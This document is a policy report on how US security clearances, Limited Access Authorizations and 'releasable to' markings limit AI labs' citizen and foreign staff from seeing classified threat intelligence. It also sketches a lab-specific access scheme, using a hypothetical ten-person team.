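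All of these numbers may be inaccurate. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned of significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). According to the recruitment guide *What DCSA Actually Does*, the audit found that 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate.

The wait for a clearance is long compared with the time between models. Suppose an Anthropic engineer had applied on 12 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5. At average processing times, a Secret clearance would arrive in late December and a Top Secret one in February 2027. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 in November, so the engineer would not have been cleared before its release. A lab would do better to seek clearances for jobs that continue from one model to the next, such as security lead, than for the team testing a particular model.

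### Interim clearances

An interim clearance, now officially called temporary eligibility, lets a US citizen see classified information before the full investigation is finished. Officials can grant one if they have no information that calls the person's eligibility into question. It lasts up to a year unless they extend it. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that an interim clearance can save several months, but that some agencies restrict the holder's work so heavily that the clearance is of little use.

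An interim Secret clearance does not cover nuclear Restricted Data, NATO information or communications security material, such as the keys for government encryption. It would therefore be of little use to the person who leads a lab's tests of its models for nuclear risks. The agencies that control intelligence sources and special programmes decide for themselves whether to accept an interim clearance. Officials can withdraw an interim clearance, and the holder has no right to appeal.

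A company can also receive an interim facility clearance. If a key manager loses an interim clearance, the company must remove that person from the post or lose its own.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of workers can start their jobs before a final decision. Permission to start work does not necessarily include access to classified information, so this figure makes early access sound easier than it is. It is also based on data from only about half of agencies.

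### Clearing experts before a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI's 2025 study of crisis staffing, based on interviews with practitioners and a review of federal hiring law, found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A crisis may call for outside experts within days or weeks. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to specially controlled intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more.

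Experts who already have clearances can also face delays. A second agency may take weeks or months to accept the first agency's decision, partly because the two apply different standards on matters such as drug use.

The study recommends clearing people before they are needed. Members of a national AI reserve corps would go through vetting in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government when called. The study also proposes:

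- a fast track for AI security experts, with money for more investigators
- greater use of interim clearances that allow meaningful work
- consistent rules for past drug use, with waivers for people whose skills are essential and who pose little risk.

The evidence about how agencies behave comes largely from unnamed experts, so it cannot show how common each problem is. The case for clearing people early is still strong, because official figures also show waits of many months. A reserve corps would mainly help the government, because a lab employee who saw classified information as a reservist could not pass it to the lab unless officials separately agreed to share it. The study leaves clearance reform for non-citizens to future research.

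### Keeping a clearance

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, which runs automated checks for new problems, such as an arrest or serious debt. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs.

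An alert does not automatically end a clearance. Many people continue working while officials look into it, but an unresolved alert can stop them from moving to a new contract or programme. Contractors have complained that DCSA sets no reliable deadline for resolving these cases.

Cleared employees must also report certain events themselves under a directive called SEAD 3. In the hypothetical team of ten, an American with a clearance would have to report a close friendship or romantic relationship with her Chinese colleague, but normally not routine work with him. She would also have to report personal trips abroad, normally before leaving. People with Top Secret clearances must also report things like foreign bank accounts and foreign property.

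The lab itself must report credible adverse information about cleared employees and suspicious attempts to get classified information from them. An employee who finds all this too intrusive can give up access, but the lab must tell the government why.

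## What can a non-citizen be shown under the present rules?

A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) lets a foreign national at a US lab see specified Secret or Confidential information for one government project. Officials must agree that the project needs that person and that the United States could release the same information to the person's country. An LAA does not cover intelligence, nuclear weapons data or anything Top Secret, which rules out much of what a lab would want its foreign staff to see.

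An LAA is much weaker than a Secret clearance, and officials do not count it as a clearance. Suppose an agency authorises a French engineer to read a Secret test report, and a colleague also sends him a Secret annex that the authorisation does not cover. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the guidance now in force, treats this as a compromise of classified information. Leaving the annex open on a shared screen could also be enough, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines access as the "ability and opportunity" to learn classified information.

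### The test

Section 117.10(k) of the contractor rules reserves LAAs for "rare circumstances". The lab must already have a facility clearance, and the request must meet four conditions:

- The person has unique or unusual skills or expertise.
- A specific government contract urgently needs those skills.
- The contract involves specified classified information.
- No US citizen who is cleared, or could be, is readily available.

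The last condition may be the hardest for a large lab, because it covers citizens who have never applied for a clearance but would probably get one. If five Americans work on the same code as the foreign expert, an official will ask why none of them can do the job. The lab would struggle to argue that the work is too urgent to wait about six and a half months for a citizen's Secret clearance, because an LAA probably takes longer. The lab's best candidate is someone who knows something no colleague does, such as the inventor of the training method the agency is asking about.

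### The application

Before applying, the lab needs either an export licence from the State Department or a written decision from a government disclosure official that the information can go to the person's country. A senior official at the agency that owns the contract must also approve the request.

Agencies used to make the case in a letter of justification. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*, an older version of the guidance, the letter had to contain:

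- the person's name, date and place of birth, job title and citizenship
- the compelling reason for not employing a cleared or clearable US citizen
- the person's unusual expertise
- the number of the one contract involved
- a list of the specific material, as precise as possible
- where the classified material was kept in relation to the person
- a plan to control access to secure areas and sensitive information
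- a statement that the information was approved for release to the person's country
- a plan for checking every year that the person was still trustworthy.

A two-page Department of Defense form, *Limited Access Authorization for Aliens and Foreign Nationals* (2021), has since replaced the letter and requires most of the same information. The test has become harder to meet. *Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for Non-U.S. Citizens*, from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, describes an even earlier letter with only six items. In that letter, the agency had to state that it could not hire a qualified citizen in time to meet the contract. A lab in a hurry would have found this easier to show than a "compelling reason".

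Once DCSA accepts the application, the employee completes the same questionnaire as a citizen. Investigators then do a Tier 5 investigation, the kind they use for Top Secret, although the employee will see nothing above Secret. Someone who has lived abroad in the past ten years may have to fill in more forms for those countries. Before it grants the LAA, DCSA also needs the lab's approved technology control plan, its written rules on which employees may access controlled technology.

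*Procedural Points #5*, a guide from the law firm Tully Rinckey, describes extra steps for someone applying for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). Security officials first interview the applicant about foreign relatives, contacts and any links to foreign governments. They may then assess the counterintelligence risk, and a bad result ends the application before the full investigation starts. A second assessment may follow the investigation, after which a senior official decides. The firm adds that an agency official is often the one who suggests an LAA to the company's chief executive. A lab that wants one for a researcher would therefore benefit from finding a supporter inside the agency first.

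There is no interim LAA, because the contractor rules bar non-citizens from temporary access. After approval, the agency must justify the LAA again at least once a year, according to Tully Rinckey. The lab's security officer must tell DCSA if the contract number or the person's citizenship changes, or if adverse information comes to light. DCSA cancels the LAA when the project ends.

### What an LAA cannot open

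The Code of Federal Regulations lists nine exclusions. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Excluded information | What this could rule out at a lab |
|---|---|
| Top Secret information | The most sensitive assessments of what a model can do |
| Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which cover nuclear weapon designs and the military's use of the weapons | Checking a model's answers against a real design |
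| Anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's country | Different documents for each nationality |
| Communications security information | Details of how the government encrypts its messages |
| Intelligence information | A report on who is trying to break into the lab |
| NATO information, with one exception | Work on a model for NATO |
| Information that officials have barred from foreign disclosure, in whole or in part | A document closed to all foreign nationals |
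| Information that another government gave in confidence | An ally's tip about a hacking group |
| Classified information from another government | An ally's secret test results |

Under the NATO exception, citizens of member states can see NATO information for a specific NATO contract if their own government confirms that they hold a NATO clearance. The regulation has no exception for other governments' secrets, but DCSA allows access if the government that supplied the information consents in writing.

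For AI labs, the rule against showing intelligence to LAA holders probably matters most. It applies at every classification level, so downgrading an intelligence report from Top Secret to Secret would not let an LAA holder see it.

Several exclusions can also apply to the same person. Suppose a foreign researcher had discovered one of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government. An agency's account of which military systems were vulnerable could be communications security information, and its assessment of whether a foreign service knew of the weakness would be intelligence. Removing only the Secret ceiling would not let the researcher see either.

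### How many people have one, and how long does it take?

Neither DCSA nor the Department of Defense appears to publish how many LAAs are in force, how many applications fail, or how long decisions take, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies refuse most requests or companies rarely ask.

A lab should probably expect to wait more than eight months for an LAA. The nearest guide is a citizen's first Top Secret clearance, which needs the same type of investigation and takes about eight months on average. That average leaves out the disclosure decision and the agency's approval, and checking a life spent partly abroad may take longer.

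### The five foreign members of the team

The team of ten includes one researcher each from Britain, Canada, France, India and China. The Secret briefing on the attempt to steal their model would almost certainly contain intelligence, and if it did, none of the five could attend under a Limited Access Authorization (LAA).

Non-citizen staff would have a better chance of access with a different kind of work. For example, the Army might hire a lab that has a facility clearance to find out why the model misreads Secret maintenance records, which contain no intelligence.

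| Researcher | The Army's maintenance records | Similar records under a NATO contract | The briefing on the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Possible, if releasable to Britain | Possible, with British confirmation of a NATO clearance | No |
| Canadian | Possible, if releasable to Canada | Possible, with Canadian confirmation | No |
| French | Possible, if releasable to France | Possible, with French confirmation | No |
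| Indian | Possible, if releasable to India | No | No |
| Chinese | Almost certainly not | No | No |

To give a non-citizen access to the Army's records, the lab would also have to explain why none of the five Americans could do the work. If the Indian researcher had written the part of the model that reads tables, she would have the strongest case based on skill. The British researcher might still be more likely to get an LAA, because the Army may be more willing to release its records to Britain than to India.

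A green card would not help the British researcher. The researcher also could not do the work from a London office, because DCSA prohibits companies from posting foreign employees abroad on programmes that involve classified access.

### Where the rule fails for AI work

**Threat briefings.** An LAA requires a contract, and a lab under attack may not have one. The contractor rules include a Homeland Security programme for sharing classified information to protect critical infrastructure. If the Secretary of Homeland Security included a lab in that programme, the lab's cleared citizens might receive a classified warning without an ordinary contract. But the section on LAAs makes no similar allowance for non-citizen staff.

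An agency could bypass the contractor rules by using the exception for non-citizens in Executive Order 12968, which has no ceiling at Secret and no list of nine exclusions. In principle, the NSA could use it to brief a British security engineer for a joint project, although the order's conditions would still apply and the agency's internal rules may be stricter. A lab cannot rely on this exception, because the agency alone decides whether to use it.

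The government has not said how it classifies the tasks in its cyber benchmark. An LAA only covers material up to Secret, so if the tasks are Top Secret, it would not let a foreign evaluation engineer inspect them, even one who built the tools the model uses to take the test. An LAA also does not cover nuclear evaluations that involve Restricted Data, whatever their classification level. The Energy Department issues permits that give private applicants access to such data, but individuals who are not US citizens cannot apply for one, according to the rule on FindLaw.

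At a lab where people change projects every few months, a researcher could easily leave a project before receiving the LAA for it. An LAA does not transfer, so the next classified project would need a new disclosure decision and justification. Officials might be able to reuse the background investigation, which would save much of the time.

An engineer who repairs a model inside a classified network may come across almost anything that users have typed into it. A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) covers only specified information that officials have already approved for release to one country. On a network full of intelligence reports, the opportunity to see them would count as access, even if the engineer never opened one. An agency could prepare a separate system with only approved data on it, and a foreign engineer could work there.

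### The case for keeping it narrow

Foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from US industry thousands of times a year, according to GAO, so a foreign intelligence service would have an interest in anyone who held an LAA. But the figure covers all kinds of attempts against all kinds of contractors, and is not evidence that people with LAAs leak more than citizens do.

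Investigators also have less information about a foreign applicant. They can check a person's years in California against US police, tax and employment records, but they depend on a foreign government's help to check years spent in its country. That government may refuse, or its intelligence service may be the one they are worried about. It may also be able to pressure relatives who still live there. These problems are small for a Canadian and severe for a Chinese citizen, which supports treating countries differently.

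The release rule is also meant to prevent a government from using one of its citizens at a US company to get a document that the United States had refused to give it. Because each LAA is limited to one project, investigators can work out after a leak what the person was allowed to see. Allies that share secrets with the United States also have reason to expect that those secrets will not reach a third country's citizen without permission.

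Other parts of the rule are harder to defend. It excludes intelligence reports even when the United States has already shared them with the person's own government, although that government may be able to brief its citizen separately. The contract requirement makes sense for an arms manufacturer, whose staff need secrets only to fulfil an order. But when a lab is under attack, it blocks a warning for a reason unrelated to whether the employee can be trusted.

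## What would an authorisation made for AI labs look like?

A lab-specific authorisation would let named employees of an AI developer see a defined set of classified information. It could cover foreign nationals, and the lab would not need a classified contract. No lab, think tank or legislator appears to have published a full design for one. The published proposals are mostly for faster clearances for citizens, or for government background checks that would not grant access to classified information.

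### What people have proposed

In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to speed up clearances for "industry professionals" and to open classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies. It also wanted the labs to work with Five Eyes agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to monitor what adversaries can do. The company did not say which staff should get clearances or at what level, and did not mention non-citizen employees.

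*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed options. It suggests that DCSA could clear lab employees whose work matters to the country but is not part of a federal contract. These employees would have to be US citizens. Alternatively, the government could run only some of the usual checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services, and tell the lab what it found. In a simpler version, the lab would submit names and receive a pass or a fail for each.

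The checks could cover foreign nationals, but would only help the lab decide whom to trust with its own models. Only citizens could get the clearances, which would give access to government secrets. An authorisation made for AI labs would have to combine the checks and the clearances, and the RAND report does not propose this.

Congress has not proposed an authorisation for AI labs either. In August 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* recommended that the bill pass, but the bill's threat-sharing pilot relies on people who already have clearances. According to ClearanceJobs, an earlier intelligence bill called for an "AI Security Playbook" covering clearance decisions, insider threats and the protection of model weights. A playbook could help a lab organise its security, but it would not make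 anyone eligible for access.

The White House has taken up a related idea in NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave officials 120 days to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The memorandum does not say whether members must be citizens or hold clearances. The Institute for Law & AI, which proposed a similar reserve, warns that stock options could give lab employees a conflict of interest during government service. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, which may contain rules on lab access that the public cannot see.

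### Existing programmes for the private sector

The Department of Homeland Security already clears security managers at companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power suppliers, even if those companies have no classified contract. The citizenship rule still applies, and Executive Order 13549, signed by President Obama in 2010, normally limits these clearances to Secret. The sponsoring agency can approve a higher level for someone with a demonstrated need.

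The Code of Federal Regulations describes a related arrangement, the classified critical infrastructure protection programme. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides who is eligible and shares classified information with selected companies to improve their cyber defences. The department also takes on most of the duties of a company's facility security officer. This arrangement would suit a lab that wanted a few briefings a year and had no other reason to set up a security office for classified work.

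Officials can also give executives a one-time briefing, often called a read-in. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and security officers, who went to more than 40 FBI field offices to join a classified video conference about attacks on their websites. This reached a whole industry quickly, but a one-off briefing doesn't help with the next attack.

AI companies may need something similar for the government's cyber tests. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials to discuss the framework for these tests. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, and it is not publicly known whether any of the representatives saw the classified standards.

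Atomic energy law goes furthest in accepting a company's own business as a reason for access. Since the 1950s the government has issued permits that let private companies use Restricted Data for civilian purposes, originally to bring them into nuclear power. An applicant must show that the data could be useful in its business, trade or profession. A permit normally lasts two years. The people who handle the data still need clearances. A similar permit for AI would let a lab say openly that it wanted threat reports to protect its own models. The AI permit would need a different nationality rule, because non-citizens cannot apply for the nuclear permits.

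None of these programmes appears to publish current numbers or an evaluation of its results. The wider record of government information-sharing is mixed. Mitch and colleagues found many federal platforms that companies hardly used or that did not improve the quality of threat information. An industry expert told them that agencies share too much technical data that companies can get themselves and too few assessments that help executives decide what to protect. An authorisation for labs would not be worth the effort if it only gave them more of this technical data, such as lists of suspicious internet addresses.

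There is slightly more evidence about programmes that screen workers without showing them secrets. Port workers, for example, go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants once had to check employees against the government's terrorist watchlist, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. A name check can therefore find people a company would want to know about, but we don't know how many of these people were dangerous, or how many harmless people the system flagged.

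### The main choices

A lab-specific authorisation could be anything from a single briefing to something close to a clearance. The two versions below are illustrations.

| Choice | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Which staff | A short list of named people | Anyone in an approved role |
| Which information | One set of reports | All reports on threats to AI developers |
| Ceiling | Secret | Top Secret for a few people |
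| Sponsor | The agency that wrote the reports | One lead agency acting for several |
| Vetting | Database checks and an interview | The investigation used for Top Secret, then continuous vetting |
| Place | A government room | A secure room at the lab |
| Duration | One briefing, or a few months | As long as the person stays in the role |
| Duties afterwards | Lifelong secrecy | Lifelong secrecy, plus reporting of foreign contacts for a set period |

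Clearance should depend on a person's role in responding to an attack. A security lead and the engineers who would have to fix a weakness have a better claim than a famous researcher with no such role. The lab would also need to get some people vetted before an attack, which the contractor rules discourage by forbidding a "cache" of cleared employees. A new authorisation could allow a small standby list, whose members would see no classified material until an official confirmed that they needed a particular report.

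**Information and classification ceiling.** Technical warning signs can often be unclassified. Classified reports would be more useful if they explained how an attacker operates, what it is trying to steal and how confident the agencies are. Secret seems a sensible ceiling for a first version, since it would cover many such reports and exclude the most sensitive. The authorisation would also have to exclude some subjects. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors' employees must be US citizens to see classified cryptographic information.

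**Sponsor.** Mitch and colleagues recommend a single federal contact for the labs, because companies find the number of agencies confusing. They suggest CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than the Commerce Department's AI centre. The NSA would know more about many of the threats, while Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has more experience of clearing people without government contracts. One of them could handle applications for both, as long as the agency that produced a report still decided who could read it.

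The depth of vetting should depend on how much harm the person could do with their access. For foreign nationals, Just Security points to an arms export rule that could serve as a model. Under that rule, nationality alone does not bar someone from certain controlled items. The employer can rely on a clearance from the host government, or check whether the person has substantial contacts with particular countries, such as regular travel or business ties. This approach would distinguish between citizens of the same country, which a simple nationality rule cannot do.

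If the government does the vetting, it can keep counterintelligence details to itself and give the lab only a recommendation. But databases contain mistakes, and an employee who fails because of an outdated record could lose an important role without learning why. The scheme would therefore need an official who wasn't involved in the original decision to review refusals. The government could still withhold details that would expose a source.

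A room at a government office would be the quickest way to let lab staff read classified reports, since a lab can wait more than a year for approval of its own secure facility. It would also stop copies from spreading through the lab's systems. But to read about an attack, an engineer would have to leave the network she was defending. During a serious incident, an official might need to bring the reports to an approved room closer to the lab.

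A reader's access could end when the work ends, but they would still be bound by the usual lifelong secrecy agreement and would have to report suspicious approaches for a period after leaving. These obligations are harder to enforce against someone who moves abroad, because the United States might have to ask another government for help, and some governments would refuse.

### Who could make the changes?

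A small trial may not need a new law, because an agency could use the exception for non-citizens in Executive Order 12968 and avoid the Limited Access Authorization process. NSPM-11 makes it easier to argue that such access serves a government purpose, since an official could describe defending a lab as a specific project under the memorandum. The exception's other conditions would still apply. For intelligence reports, the agency would also have to follow the Director of National Intelligence's policies.

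A permanent scheme would need more people to agree:

| Change | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Brief selected non-citizens on one project under the existing exception | An agency, following intelligence-release rules where they apply |
| Bring a lab's cleared citizens into the critical infrastructure programme | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Drop the contract requirement from Limited Access Authorizations for urgent threat warnings | The Defense Department, by amending its regulation with other agencies |
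| Create a standing category for lab staff, including foreign nationals | The President, by executive order |
| Let foreign nationals see more than the United States would release to their countries | The President, for most information |
| Require agencies to run the scheme, and pay for more investigators | Congress |
| Change what the Atomic Energy Act requires for nuclear weapons data | Congress |
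| Override state employment law for vetting in sensitive AI roles | Congress |

The President can change the citizenship rule because it is in an executive order. The next president could change it back as easily, as happened to President Biden's AI memorandum. A lab that reorganised its security team around the new access might therefore prefer a statute.

The government would also need new authority and procedures for DCSA to vet lab employees without granting them clearances, according to Mitch and colleagues. Under a California law, a company that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee may have to tell the employee what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that Congress could override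 these requirements for a small number of AI roles and leave the rest of the law in place.

### One set of reports for the team of ten

Suppose the NSA has eight Secret reports on a foreign intelligence service that is trying to break into the computers where a team at an AI lab trains its model. The agency offers the reports to the lab as a single set, in a government room, for 90 days. It uses the existing exception for the team's non-citizens, so it does not need a new executive order.

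The NSA first asks who would act on the reports. The lab names five people: two Americans who run the computers, the British researcher who wrote the software that schedules training runs, the Indian researcher who manages the training data, and the Chinese researcher who maintains the monitoring tools. The other five do not need the reports for their work, so they are not on the list, although three of them are American.

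Officials then check what the United States could release to each country. In this example, it could release all eight reports to Britain, five to India and none to China. The NSA could give the Indian researcher only those five, but then the readers would have to remember who had seen what. Instead it removes details of its sources from the other three until it can release them to India as well. Everyone reads the same set and can discuss it freely in the room, but the Americans and the British researcher lose some detail they could otherwise have seen.

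The timing depends on vetting. A non-citizen's investigation alone would probably take longer than the 90-day reading period, so the plan would work only if the lab had put its people on a standby list months earlier. If investigators could not check the Indian researcher's last ten years, she would be dropped at this stage.

| Person | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two Americans who run the computers | They read the set, using Secret clearances |
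| British researcher | Reads the set under the exception |
| Indian researcher | Reads the set if her investigation succeeds |
| Chinese researcher | Does not read it, but receives unclassified instructions |
| Three other Americans, and the Canadian and French researchers | Receive the same unclassified instructions |

The four readers leave their phones outside, and an official records what each of them opens. They cannot take notes away. Before leaving, they write a one-page list of actions, such as replacing a piece of software and changing certain passwords. The official removes anything that would reveal the intelligence and clears the page for release. All ten people can then use it.

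The Chinese researcher may now have to change a monitoring tool without knowing why. He could make a worse repair as a result, and he would probably guess that he was excluded because of his nationality. One of the readers can check his work against what they remember from the reports, but they cannot explain a mistake to him if the explanation is classified.

The lab then searches its systems and reports the result to the NSA, even if it finds nothing. The permission ends after 90 days. If the British researcher later joins a company in London, they lose access but are still bound to secrecy.

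### Would it overload the people who do the vetting?

Mitch and colleagues warn that vetting private AI staff could add to delays at DCSA. Investigators who are vetting lab employees have less time to vet other people, such as an engineer the Navy needs to repair a submarine.

The number of applicants could be small. If six labs each put 50 people forward, there would be 300. DCSA had about 12,000 Secret and Top Secret cases waiting for a decision in March 2026, so 300 more would have added 2.5 percent. Foreign nationals' cases would take up more time than their share of the total suggests, because investigators may need help from other governments. The labs could pay a fee to cover the cost, if Congress allowed it, but training more investigators would still take time. Limiting the number of applicants would be a more reliable way to guard against delays.

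### Would the exception keep growing?

Someone who has read a report will often need help from a colleague who has not. The colleague's manager will then want to understand the problem, and a second team will ask for the same access. Each request may be reasonable, but granting them all could turn a small exception into a second clearance system with weaker rules. Secrets also become harder to protect as more people learn them.

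Some senators already worry about access without clearances. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes a provision in the 2027 intelligence bill that targets "uncleared access to classified intelligence". A president who created a new exception for AI labs should expect questions from the committee that wrote the bill.

It would help to cap the number of readers, publish a count each year, and set a date on which the scheme would expire unless officials renewed it. The expiry date is probably the most important. Officials can quietly raise a cap when a lab says it needs one more person, but to renew the scheme they would have to show what the access had achieved. For example, they could report how many classified briefings led a lab to fix something that an unclassified warning had missed. If there were none after three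 years, the scheme should end.

### Why should AI labs get special treatment?

A special route for some of the world's richest companies could look like a reward for lobbying, because other organisations have similar problems. Chipmakers, drug companies and universities also employ many foreign nationals and attract foreign spies. Local governments have trouble with clearances too, and CyberScoop reports that a House intelligence bill would have GAO examine how clearances hinder information-sharing with states and local areas.

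The government could answer part of this objection by basing eligibility on the threat. A company would qualify if a foreign state was targeting its technology, the technology was important to national security, and the people able to protect it included foreign nationals. AI labs might be the first to meet that test, but a chipmaker could meet it too. This would be fairer, but the extra applicants would make the scheme harder to keep small. A trial limited to AI labs is easier to defend if it has an end date and the government publishes enough about the results for other industries to make their own case.

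Smaller AI developers could also lose out to the large labs, which have Washington offices and contacts in the agencies. The scheme's administrators should therefore publish its entry criteria and offer the same threat reports to every developer that meets them and faces the same threat.

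## Can "releasable to" markings let allied nationals in?

A "releasable to" marking names the countries with which US officials may share a classified document. It could help British and Canadian staff at a US lab, but it allows release to their governments and does not by itself entitle anyone to read the document. Each person would still need a clearance, a reason to see it and an official route for receiving it.

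### How to read a marking

Every page of a classified US document has a line at the top and bottom giving its level and any limits on who may see it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), the rulebook of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes this example:

**SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY**

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SECRET | The classification level. Readers need a Secret clearance or higher. |
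| // | A divider between different types of marking |
| REL TO | "Authorized for release to" the countries that follow |
| USA | The United States, which always comes first |
| FVEY | The Five Eyes: Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States |

A document marked "releasable to" is closed to every country not on the marking's list. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", closes a document to all foreign governments and to anyone who is not a US citizen, unless the agency that produced the information approves its release.

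Officials can also put NOFORN on some sensitive unclassified information. The Defense Department guidance page *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* confirms that green card holders cannot see such material. A lab that receives an unclassified warning should therefore check the marking before forwarding it to the whole security team.

If an intelligence report has no release marking, only cleared Americans can read it until an official decides otherwise. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* describes two further markings. RELIDO lets senior disclosure officials decide on release without consulting the agency that wrote the report. DISPLAY ONLY lets the listed countries see the information but not keep a copy.

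Each paragraph has its own marking, and the line at the top of the page must reflect the strictest one. A single NOFORN paragraph makes an entire ten-page report NOFORN. If one paragraph is releasable to Japan and New Zealand and another only to New Zealand, the report is releasable only to New Zealand. A lab that wants its British staff to read a report could ask the agency to move the restricted paragraphs into a separate annex.

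### Who decides on release?

The agency that produced the intelligence normally decides. Its head appoints a senior official to run the process, and foreign disclosure officers approve or refuse individual requests. They follow ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive first issued in 2013, and the more detailed tests in ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*.

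A release must fit US foreign policy and bring the United States an identifiable benefit. Helping US counterintelligence is one of the listed benefits, so protecting a lab from foreign spies could qualify. The officer must also be confident that the other government will protect the information about as well as the United States does, use it only for the agreed purpose and not pass it on without permission.

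Some intelligence is much harder to release:

- Intelligence from another government needs that government's consent.
- Non-public intelligence about a US person is off limits unless US surveillance and privacy rules allow its release. This could affect a briefing about an American employee whom officials suspect of spying.
- A report that identifies a source generally needs approval from the Director of National Intelligence.
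- So does a report that reveals intelligence about the receiving country. If an attack on a lab ran through a Canadian company, the details could be difficult to release to Canada.

A lab cannot start this process alone, because requests come from US government organisations. The agency that produced the intelligence should generally answer a routine request within seven working days, although it can take longer if it explains the delay. Vetting, by comparison, takes months. If the agency refuses, it must give written reasons, and the requester can suggest different wording. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve. Agency heads can also approve emergency releases.

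These rules cover intelligence. Classified military information falls under a separate National Disclosure Policy, and nuclear weapons data can go to another government only under a cooperation agreement that meets the Atomic Energy Act's requirements. A decision to release an NSA threat report to Britain would therefore not cover the Army's maintenance records or data from a nuclear test.

### Why a British passport is not enough

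The directive allows release to "foreign entities", meaning governments, international organisations and coalitions of states. The Federation of American Scientists points out that individual foreign nationals do not ordinarily count. For example, the NSA could give a report marked as releasable to Britain to British officials, but the marking alone would not allow it to give the report to a British researcher at a private US company, because the researcher has no role in the British government.

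The Director of National Intelligence can designate other recipients, and could in principle use this power to cover a few named employees from allied countries without waiting for Congress. The designation would only allow them to receive the information, and someone would still have to vet them.

For a British or Canadian employee of a US lab to read a classified document on the basis of a home clearance, several things would have to happen:

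1. US officials approve the information for release to the employee's country.
2. The home government clears the employee to the right level.
3. That government confirms the clearance to the US government through official channels. This confirmation is called a security assurance.
4. A US official authorises the lab to disclose the information to the employee, through the contract or an export licence.
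5. An official accepts that the employee needs the information.

The third step means an employee cannot just show a certificate to the lab's security officer. A bigger limitation for staff of US companies is that DCSA describes relying on a home clearance only for NATO contracts. Other contracts require a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). The LAA application can include a foreign clearance certificate, but the certificate does not replace the US investigation.

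An LAA does not give access to intelligence. A release marking on a briefing about an attempt to steal a model would therefore help the British researcher only if the NSA used the exception for non-citizens in Executive Order 12968 or if British officials gave the briefing themselves.

A person's employer can therefore matter more than their passport. Suppose three British citizens want to read a Secret threat report marked for release to Britain:

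| British citizen | Possible route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence official in Britain | Reads the British government's copy | Showing a need to know |
| Engineer at a cleared company in Britain | Receives it from the British government | The US agency must agree to share it with the company |
| Researcher at a US lab in California | An individual exception, or a briefing from British officials | No routine process exists |

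The United States has security agreements with many governments. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *International security requirements*, each side promises to protect the other's secrets to substantially the same degree. But the agreements do not commit either government to share anything, and they do not authorise the release of any particular document.

### Seven readers out of ten

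For the team of ten, half of them American, the marking sets the maximum number who could read a Secret report:

| Marking | Who could qualify | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SECRET//NOFORN | The Americans | 5 |
| SECRET//REL TO USA, CAN, GBR | The Americans and the British and Canadian researchers | 7 |
| SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY | The same seven people | 7 |
| SECRET//REL TO USA, FRA, FVEY | The same seven and the French researcher | 8 |

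All seven could read the Five Eyes version only if each was cleared, needed the report and had an approved way to access it. If two of the Americans had no clearance and Britain had never vetted the British researcher, at most four could read it.

The French researcher cannot read the Five Eyes version, even though France is a NATO ally. Adding France to the list would mean deciding that the French government could have the report. The Indian researcher would need a similar decision for India, and the United States would be very unlikely to give China a report on an attempted theft.

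The second and third markings cover the same members of the team, but the Five Eyes marking also makes the report releasable to Australia and New Zealand. If the lab is the only reason for wider release, naming only Britain and Canada exposes the information to fewer people.

### People with two nationalities

Americans with a second nationality count as US citizens for these markings. The Defense Department's guidance lets them see NOFORN material if they are working for the US government or on its behalf. If the Canadian researcher became a US citizen, kept her Canadian passport and got a US clearance, her access would no longer depend on whether a report was releasable to Canada.

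The answer is less clear for someone with two foreign nationalities. If the French researcher also had a British passport, Britain might be able to clear the researcher and send an assurance to the United States. But on intelligence networks, access to a REL TO document depends on a user's recorded "country affiliation", and ODNI also has agencies record which government body a foreign user supports. US officials would have to decide whether the researcher's connection to Britain was strong enough, and might still want to examine the connection to France.

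### How British vetting works

Britain's two main clearances are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). The details of access and checks below come from the UK Government's *National security vetting* guidance.

| | Security Check | Developed Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Main access | Regular, unsupervised access to Secret material | Regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material |
| Other access | Occasional, supervised access to Top Secret | Top Secret codeword material, which has extra restrictions |
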